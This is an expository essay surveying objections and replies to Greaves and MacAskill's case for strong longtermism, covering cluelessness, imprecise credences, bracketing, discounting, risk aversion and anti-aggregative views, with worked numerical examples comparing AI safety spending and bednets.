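The most doubtful part of the argument is its claim about how wide the set must be, which Mogensen admits he cannot prove. Ignorance does not always call for imprecise credences. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, you draw a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads is matched by one equally biased towards tails. You don't know how your coin is biased, but your credence that it will land heads should be exactly one half. Mogensen relies on the intuition that our evidence about charities is not like this. That seems right for bednets, since the arguments about population don't come in matching pairs.

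He expects similar results for GiveWell's other top charities. He is also sceptical of projects aimed directly at the far future, though they might seem to avoid the problem. Nobody can observe their results over thousands of years, so we have no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims and no prospect of getting it. He therefore doubts that a donor who follows the maximality rule would have to choose them.

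The rule wouldn't forbid them either, so a donor could permissibly fund AI safety, bednets or wishes for seriously ill children. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual rankings, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them while taking both the long term and our ignorance seriously.

### Changing the rule

The maximality rule can permit an option that isn't best on any function. Suppose that on one function, nets do 100 units of good and family planning does 100 units of harm, while on another, nets do the harm and family planning does the good. Wishes do 1 unit of good on both. Neither alternative beats wishes on both functions, so the rule permits wishes. A stricter rule would permit only options that are best on at least one function, which would exclude wishes here. Mogensen accepts that this could matter, although he isn't sure that we know of a family planning project that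 works without harmful side effects.

The stricter rule gives longtermists little help, because it still permits both AI safety and bednets if each is best on a different function. A more cautious rule would judge each option by its lowest expected value on any function, but Mogensen thinks it is unreasonable to require such pessimism.

The philosopher Adam Elga goes further and objects to imprecise credences themselves. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and another pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But if your credence in rain ranges from below 40% to above 60%, each bet has a negative expected value for some credences in that range, so the maximality rule lets you refuse both. Anyone who keeps the rule but considers it irrational to refuse both bets has to accept that two choices can each be rational but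 irrational together.

If rationality requires precise credences instead, every option has a single expected value and we can compare them all. Greaves points out that two people with the same evidence might then rank the options differently because their credences differ. Someone who trusts the longtermist figures can act on them, but has no argument to give a person who doesn't.

In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), David Thorstad and Mogensen argued that it can be rational to follow a simple procedure that ignores long-term effects, even if those effects matter most to how good the outcome is. This is a plausible account of everyday decisions, but it is less useful to a foundation whose whole purpose is to choose between the near and far future.

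*Tough Enough?* (2022) examines robust satisficing, a rule from policy analysis that favours options with acceptable results across a wide range of possible futures over those that are best in one. The paper asks whether the rule implicitly relies on the probabilities it is meant to do without, and why we should settle for an acceptable result instead of the best one. In *Cluelessness and rational choice* (2019), Herlitz accepts that the aim of doing the most good only partly determines what we should do, and adds a further method for deciding.

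### Greaves and MacAskill's replies

Greaves and MacAskill agree that simple cluelessness is harmless, but deny that funding AI safety is a case of it. They think it is too pessimistic to insist that such funding is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

Greaves and MacAskill also discuss unawareness, the problem that we haven't thought of many relevant possibilities. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would probably not have considered the benefits of science, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. They say we can include a catch-all possibility in our calculations to represent everything we haven't thought of. They add that undiscovered options don't threaten the argument, since it needs only a lower limit on the good we can do for the far future. That is true, but it doesn't help with undiscovered effects of the options we already know about.

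The catch-all needs a probability and a value, and it is hard to see how we could estimate either. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, argue that unawareness should therefore make our credences very imprecise. We know the unforeseen effects of past projects only up to the present, which limits what a longtermist could learn from them, since most of the effects at issue here would come much later.

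A related problem is that some of the estimates may be arbitrary. Trials and surveys support the estimates for bednets, while those for AI safety rest largely on judgement. In a 2020 essay, *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Vaden Masrani objected that longtermists compare invented numbers with numbers based on data as if both were equally trustworthy. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this objection, but reply that a credence can be unreasonable even if nobody has a conclusive argument against it. They think any credences on which strong longtermism fails are unreasonable in this way, though they acknowledge that others disagree.

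Some people also prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, which is called ambiguity aversion. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. This seems to favour bednets, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world turns out, not about ambiguity in how much difference she makes. If you already have a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, a second ticket that pays $100 if the same ball is black guarantees you $100. The second ticket removes the ambiguity even though its own odds are unknown. Extinction risk is already highly ambiguous, with published estimates from about 1% to 50%, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason why preparing for pandemics would make it more so.

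They also consider ambiguity aversion irrational. Mogensen is more tolerant of it and sees allowing it as an advantage of the maximality rule.

### Could AI safety work do net harm?

Greaves and MacAskill respond to imprecision much as they respond to arbitrariness. They take no position on whether imprecise credences are rational, but they don't think any reasonable set of credence functions includes one on which AI safety work saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. They admit this is less clear than their claim about precise credences.

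This reply leaves out the most threatening functions, those on which the work does net harm. The 0.001 is the product of a small population, a small risk and a small success rate, so it can never be negative. A critic can ask why the set should exclude functions that give negative values. Suppose one function gives $1 billion of AI safety spending a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing one. Even on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, every $100 spent then causes an expected loss equivalent to 50 lives. On the main estimate of 10²⁴, the loss is 500 billion lives. A larger future increases both the expected benefit and the expected harm, so its size cannot settle whether the work is good or bad.

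Kollin and colleagues think Greaves and MacAskill are too confident, and cite several examples of possible harm given by the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. Publicity about catastrophic risks could give malicious people ideas.

The objection can be troubling even to someone who thinks these outcomes are unlikely, because the evidence need only allow one probability function on which they outweigh the benefits. Greaves and MacAskill's remark about excessive pessimism is a fair answer to someone who is confident that success and harm are equally likely, but not to someone who thinks the evidence leaves the question open. To answer that person, a longtermist would have to show that a particular project is beneficial on every reasonable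 reading of the evidence.

This might be possible for tracking asteroids, which has few obvious ways to cause extinction. Even then, asteroid tracking might not be better than bednets on every function, because the long-run effects of bednets are highly uncertain.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that axiological strong longtermism would not be determinately true if, for each far-future project, the benefits were no larger on some function than the near-term benefits of bednets. They may be conceding too much, because in the toy case far-future effects decide the comparison at both ends of the range. If AI safety work is harmful on one function, some other option, such as opposing that work, might do enormous good on that function. Strong longtermism could therefore be true on every function even if we had no idea which option to choose. Kollin and colleagues mainly object that strong longtermism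 stops guiding action in this way when our credences are imprecise enough.

### Is survival good?

Longtermists' calculations in favour of preventing extinction also assume that future lives will be good on average for millions or even billions of years. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, doubts that we can know this, because long-range forecasts have a poor record, as Tarsney also stresses. If we are completely ignorant about whether the future will be good or bad, the two possibilities balance and the long-term future has an expected value of zero. Kruus finds that some global health charities are then more cost-effective than reducing existential risk.

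An exact balance is difficult to defend, however. Rising life expectancy is some reason for optimism, and the suffering of animals is some reason for pessimism. These considerations don't mirror each other, so by Greaves's criteria this is a case of complex cluelessness. That would make the value of survival indeterminate rather than zero.

Greaves and MacAskill's partial answer is that some AI safety work aims to improve a civilisation that would last a long time anyway, so it could be worthwhile even if extinction would not be bad. But the same work probably also changes the chance of extinction, so its value still depends partly on whether survival is good.

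### Setting unclear effects aside

Many people would respond by giving to the malaria charity and ignoring whatever they can't assess. Kollin and colleagues try to turn that instinct into a theory they call bracketing.

They illustrate it with a simplified version of Mogensen's case. A donation to the malaria charity does 10 units of good for one child, and a donation to Make-A-Wish does 1 unit for another. Future generations gain 50 units if resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The probability of running out is 30% with the Make-A-Wish donation, but anywhere from 30% to 80% with the malaria donation, depending on the probability function. The total expected value is therefore 6 for the Make-A-Wish donation and between −60 and 15 for the malaria donation, so neither is better on every probability function. But if we set aside future generations, for whom the comparison is unclear,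 the malaria donation is better because it does 10 units of good rather than 1.

In the bottom-up version of the theory, we set aside each individual for whom we can't tell which option is better, then add up the effects on everyone else. This can give absurd results. Suppose we have no idea how a coin will land, and can choose between these options:

| | Heads: Ann, Bob, Cat | Tails: Ann, Bob, Cat | Total either way |
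|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

Option B does more good however the coin lands. But we can't tell which option is better for Bob or for Cat, so under bottom-up bracketing we consider only Ann and pick A. The EA Forum essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) still explores this version as a person-centred response to cluelessness.

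Kollin and colleagues prefer a top-down version, which uses the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so the top-down version gives the correct answer, B. Both versions can produce cycles, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone who follows such a ranking might make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. To avoid this, they add a rule for evaluating whole plans instead of single choices.

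Bracketing can also fail to give an answer. Suppose bednets help a child by 10 units, help one group of future people by between 1 and 100, and harm another group by between 1 and 100, with the two amounts varying independently across the set. We can tell whether the nets are good or bad for each of the three, but not whether they are good or bad overall. The largest groups with a clear verdict then conflict, because the nets are better for the child and the first future group taken together but worse for the second future group. Kollin and colleagues could reply that such cases are rare, because we are generally clueless about what is better for any particular people in the far future.

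They conclude that bracketing favours the near future over the far future. AI safety could still be the better choice for its near-future benefits alone if the risk of AI catastrophe is high enough. With 10 billion lives at stake this century, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.01 lives in the near future, less than half as many as bednets. But those figures are based on a risk of only 0.1%. With a 5% risk and the same proportional reduction, $100 would save 0.5 lives, twenty times as many as bednets. This argument holds only if we aren't also clueless about whether AI safety work lowers the risk this century.

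## From what is best to what we ought to do

The calculations so far give lives equal weight no matter when they are lived, and assume that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent future people from being born. Greaves and MacAskill think their conclusion about value holds under most changes to such assumptions. They need a further argument to show that we ought to act on it, because most people think we are sometimes permitted, and sometimes required, to do less than the best.

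### Discounting later lives

Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight simply because it comes later, even if it is certain to come. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument.

The 2019 draft by Greaves and MacAskill illustrates this with a discount rate of 1% a year. At that rate, welfare t years from now counts e^(−0.01t) times as much as welfare today. If the same number of equally happy people live in every year of an endless future, welfare after the first century makes up e^(−1), or about 37%, of the total. The draft puts later welfare at about a third of the first century's, but the correct ratio is 0.37 to 0.63, or about 0.58. A third is closer to later welfare's share of the total. The error doesn't affect the point, since all welfare after the first century still counts for less than the welfare within it.

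At 10 billion lives per century, the whole discounted future is worth only 10 billion lives, of which 3.7 billion come after the first century. On the usual assumptions about AI safety, $100 would then save the equivalent of 0.0037 lives in the far future, compared with 0.025 lives if spent on bednets. Space settlement wouldn't change this result, because a life 10,000 years away would count for about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ as much as a life today, and filling the galaxy would take much longer than that.

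Few philosophers accept pure time preference. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, asks us to imagine that the universe freezes at midnight for a thousand years and nobody notices. You would have just as much reason to buy your partner a birthday present today, although the birthday is now a thousand years further away. Economists are more divided. In a survey of experts on discounting that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% favoured a rate of zero or nearly zero. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, defend caring less about wellbeing the further in the future it is, partly on grounds of equality and special duties.

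Special duties alone probably don't discount the interests of future people enough to defeat the case for longtermism. We may owe more to relatives, friends and people who have helped us than to our distant descendants. But as Riedener points out, we also owe something to strangers, and a quadrillion strangers would still matter enormously.

### Extinction without victims

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. If humanity died out, the people who would have lived later would never exist, so none of them would be worse off. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but that is a near-future harm. The view therefore removes most of the value in the calculations for asteroids and pandemics.

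Greaves and MacAskill therefore rely instead on the risk that AI would leave a large population under a hostile system or a dictator. Suppose this is only a tenth of the AI risk in their calculation, and the lives in such a future would be barely worth living. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, spending $100 to reduce this risk would still do as much good as saving 10 lives, 400 times as much as spending it on bednets.

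This retreat works on "wide" person-affecting views, which match the people in one possible future with those in another and compare their welfare, even if they are different people. It fails on "narrow" views, which treat futures with different people as incomparable and which Greaves and MacAskill consider implausible. The retreat also depends even more on AI safety, whose cost-effectiveness was already the least certain input.

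### Risk aversion and the worst future

Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion strengthens their case, because the projects they favour mostly aim to prevent catastrophes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that even moderate risk aversion could favour ending humanity sooner, because his model includes outcomes worse than extinction.

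He considers four futures, measured in years of life at an extremely high level of pleasure. The last column shows the weight a moderately risk-averse person gives each future. Such a person would take 36 units for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000000032 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
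| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000015 |

The weights come from a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. An outcome's weight is R(the probability of doing at least as well) minus R(the probability of doing better), where R(x) = x^1.5 here. The best future therefore gets a weight of (1/100,000)^1.5, and the worst gets 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5. For this person, the worst future has nearly five times the weight of the best, whereas in an ordinary expected value calculation the best has 100 times the weight of the worst.

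Suppose a charity lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. Its expected value is about a billion units. But the risk-averse person ranks it below doing nothing, because it makes the miserable future slightly more likely. The same person ranks a charity that raises the probability of extinction by the same amount above both.

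Pettigrew thinks this may apply even to donors who are not risk-averse themselves. He imagines the leader of eight climbers roped together, who must choose between a dangerous ascent and a safe retreat. Five of the group would go on and three would not. He thinks the leader should turn back, because anyone making a decision that could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the cautious. He doesn't conclude that we should hasten extinction, and leaves open whether to reject the longtermist's other assumptions instead.

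Although he describes the first charity as improving future lives too, his figures leave the relative odds of happy and miserable futures unchanged. The charity adds only about one in a trillion to the probability of misery. If its work to improve future lives cut that probability by two in a trillion, it would be the best of the three options even for the risk-averse person. So the model is a serious problem for work that only keeps humanity alive, but it favours work to prevent terrible futures, which a person-affecting view also still supports.

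### From high stakes to a duty

Deontic strong longtermism says that in the most important decisions we face today, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future and does much more good then than in the near future. Someone who thinks we must always do what is best gets this directly from the claim about value. For everyone else, Greaves and MacAskill offer the stakes-sensitivity argument:

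1. If a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and any personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions we face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

A side-constraint is a rule against certain acts, such as torture, even when they would do more good. A personal prerogative is a permission to favour one's own life and projects over the general good. According to axiological strong longtermism, near-best options are also near-best for the far future, so the duty to choose a near-best option is also a duty to choose one that is near-best for the far future.

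The first premise is fairly modest, since it allows that we may always save our own child, or must never torture anyone. It only denies that minor considerations can outweigh enormous stakes. Most people think it is right to lie if a friend's life depends on it, and that people in wartime can have a duty to give up luxuries or accept danger.

Greaves and MacAskill support the second premise by appealing to the size of the future. They say the stakes are high "at least" on their main and low population estimates, but do not say the same of the restricted estimate. A reader who rules out both space settlement and digital minds therefore has less reason to accept the duty, although AI safety still looks far better than bednets on the restricted estimate.

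Neither premise refers to the people we could have helped instead. A donor who funds AI safety may fail to save a child from malaria, and the child's claim to be helped is neither a side-constraint nor one of the donor's personal prerogatives.

### Many small claims against a few large ones

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) describes a bystander who can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but stopping it will make the passengers late. Most people think she must stop it, however many passengers there are. Anti-aggregationists explain this by saying that many small claims can't add up to outweigh one very large claim. Partially aggregative views allow claims to add up if they are similar enough in size, so we may save ten people from losing the use of all their limbs instead of saving one person from death.

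Curran then describes a philanthropist who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research to protect a country of 100 million people, cutting each person's risk of dying in a catastrophe from 1 in a million to 5 in 10 million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but improves each person's chance of survival by 1 in 2 million. If a person's claim to help shrinks with the probability that the help will save them, each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as that of anyone in the country.

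Curran argues that future people's claims are extremely weak whether we consider each person's chances beforehand or whoever would actually die. The second approach would support the research if the 100 million people faced separate risks, because the research would then almost certainly save someone. But a catastrophe kills all of them or none, and the research probably makes no difference to which happens. Curran therefore argues that funding long-term projects may be wrong, not just optional.

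Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, uses two example donors to reach a similar conclusion. Lisa can save one person's life or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over several centuries. Sarah can give money to about a thousand very poor households or fund AI research that has a tiny chance of helping a vast number of future people. Anti-aggregationists would tell Lisa to save the life and would probably tell Sarah to help the households.

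Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning proves too much. A British citizen deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a voter in a general election, could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person. Yet in some such cases people clearly have a duty to act, and the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

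This is a large concession, because small benefits can still matter on partially aggregative views. Heikkinen explains that you can have a duty to vote and still have to miss the election to save someone's life.

But Sarah's case is less damaging than Lisa's. Heikkinen accepts that saving enough statistical lives takes priority over saving one identified person, and therefore assumes that the AI donation is better in expectation, but not overwhelmingly better. On the main estimate in "The Case for Strong Longtermism", AI safety is 40 trillion times as good as bednets. Sarah's case doesn't give someone who accepts that estimate a reason to help the households.

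The objection is also weaker for governments than for private donors. If bednets cost $5 each and save one life per $4,000 spent, each net has a 1 in 800 chance of saving someone. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower everyone's risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, a benefit 125 times smaller for each person. A donor with $10,000 can give 2,000 people that 1 in 800 chance, but spending the same sum on AI safety would lower each person's risk by only 1 in 10 billion. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) likewise argues that the usual case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals.

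Heikkinen suggests that longtermists could limit their thesis to claims of similar strength, which might lead them to focus on preventing extreme suffering. But they would then have to give up much of the case for preventing extinction, so Heikkinen thinks they should argue against anti-aggregationism instead.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Almost anything we do to change the distant future also changes who lives in it. If we make the future happier, we don't make the people in it better off, because without our action they would not have existed. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984.

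Mogensen's *Staking our future* (2019) attacks the step from value to duty. Southan's *Summary* presents the argument through a woman called Hiroko, who will be equally content whether or not she has a child. She is permitted to have a mildly happy child instead of none, and to have no child even if she could have had a gloriously happy one. It is then hard to see why she must have the gloriously happy child instead of the mildly happy one, who would be a different person.

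The same seems true if she faces this choice again and again, so she could permissibly bring about a mildly happy future instead of a wonderful one. This is because moral reasons can justify an act without requiring it. For example, you can be justified in breaking an important promise to save a stranger at great risk to yourself, even though you have no duty to take that risk. On this view, the far future may be important enough to justify neglecting some duties to people alive now, but we have no duty to make it as happy as possible. Someone who ignores the far future still has to meet those duties to people alive now.

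Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If effects on such people could never create duties, governments would have little duty to prevent the damage, and that conclusion is clearly wrong.

The answer works against anyone who dismisses identity-changing effects altogether. It is weaker against Mogensen, because his argument is about making good lives even better, while climate change threatens to make many lives bad. We can have a duty to prevent famine in 2200 without having a duty to make everyone in 2200 ecstatic. His argument is therefore compatible with a duty to prevent a miserable future under a permanent dictatorship.

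### Sacrifice and atrocity

The duty is easiest to defend when someone has already decided how much to give away, or is choosing between careers that help others. Greaves and MacAskill find it less clear how much people should give in total, and how much a society should sacrifice. They allow that there may be a limit to what the duty requires, but think rich people and rich societies are far from reaching it.

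Whether we would ever reach such a limit depends heavily on the benefit ratio. Greaves and Tarsney assume that the world spends about $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk, and that each doubling of spending brings the same additional benefit. If the next dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of world output. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%, which would leave around $3,600 per person per year for everything else.

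Greaves and Tarsney describe a bleak society in which most people work on preventing catastrophes and live on rice and beans, with little healthcare and no entertainment. They think direct work on risk would more likely run into diminishing returns soon, after which education and good government would become better ways to protect the future. People would also rebel against the bleak version. Even if it were best, we might have no duty to go that far, though Greaves and Tarsney think we would probably have a duty to move some way towards it.

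Greaves and MacAskill argue that the long-term benefits of the French Revolution could not have justified the guillotine, because rules against such acts are absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar benefit. Their argument for strong longtermism doesn't justify atrocities, since its first premise applies only when no serious side-constraint does. But it doesn't explain why those constraints should hold when 10²⁴ lives are at stake, and a reader who thinks they are only nearly absolute may still worry.

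### How many decisions are like this?

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that far-future benefits rarely swamp near-future ones, and gives three reasons.

First, very large long-term effects may be extremely improbable. If an option's long-term effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than 50 lives is less than one in a million. Some historical evidence supports this. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and economists found no lasting difference in poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed parts of Vietnam. Possible exceptions, such as the effect of the African slave trade on trust, are rare and disputed.

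The second is that possible benefits and harms tend to cancel out. Thorstad calls this washing out, although the term more often refers to effects that fade over time. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse.

The third is that we don't know about most of our options. Perhaps treating seventeen particular children for blindness, on just the right days, would transform the world's future, but a donor choosing between half a dozen charities has no way to find those children.

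Thorstad accepts that none of this greatly affects the Spaceguard Survey, because extinction is permanent, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and NASA knew what to do. He estimates that the survey cost at most $7 per expected future life saved, assuming 10¹³ future lives. That figure seems to leave out the probability of an impact, which he puts at 1 in 6,000 per century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, roughly ten times the cost of saving a life with bednets. The two costs would be about equal if there were 10¹⁴ future lives, so even his best example depends on a fairly large number of future lives.

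He is more doubtful about AI and engineered pandemics, where there is less evidence and projects can backfire. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry safer, and may instead have helped fund the danger. Here he disagrees with Greaves and MacAskill, whose thesis covers only spending and career choices but relies heavily on the example of AI. The rest of his argument is compatible with theirs.

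It is a bigger problem for the expansive longtermism that Greaves and Tarsney describe, which holds that nearly every choice depends on the far future. They consider an argument that this includes even the choice of breakfast. A nutritious breakfast makes you slightly more productive, productivity affects economic growth, and growth probably makes some difference to how the far future goes. If 10³⁰ lives are at stake, that tiny influence could outweigh the taste of the food.

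The argument works only if work on existential risk is astronomically better than the best near-term projects. If it is only 10 or 100 times as good, the remote effect on that risk of a choice like what to eat for breakfast will usually matter less than the choice's more immediate effects. Greaves and Tarsney find the argument suggestive but inconclusive. The minimal version of longtermism might require spending less than 2% of world output, and a transport minister can accept it and still plan bus routes around the needs of passengers.

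### Replies in the 2025 collection

The collection that contains the final version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" also includes some of the main replies to it. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, the view that an act is right only if we can justify it to each person it affects. This goes further than her train example because the stakes-sensitivity argument starts by asking which outcome is best overall, and many contractualists don't ask that. Greaves and MacAskill expect any theory that doesn't ask it to need some other explanation of why large stakes override minor constraints, and think it would probably lead to similar conclusions. But contractualists can explain many of those cases by how much is at stake for one person, such as the friend whose life depends on a lie.

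Riedener grants the longtermist's claims about probability and population and asks whether we should care as much about people in a million years as about strangers today. He imagines a Zen teacher who realises that she has never valued meditation and took it up to impress a former partner. Her life seems inauthentic because she has built it around something she doesn't appreciate. He thinks we would be in a similar position if we devoted ourselves to the far future, whose friendships and art may be beyond our understanding. He adds that helping people so indirectly gives our lives less meaning than helping people now.

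He still believes we should do much more for the far future than we do, but thinks we should often help people today even when a longtermist project would do more good in expectation. His argument depends on how strange future lives will be, so it is more convincing for future people's pleasures than for their pains. We may not be able to appreciate a concert performed with magnets, one of his examples, but we know why a lifetime of agony would be bad.
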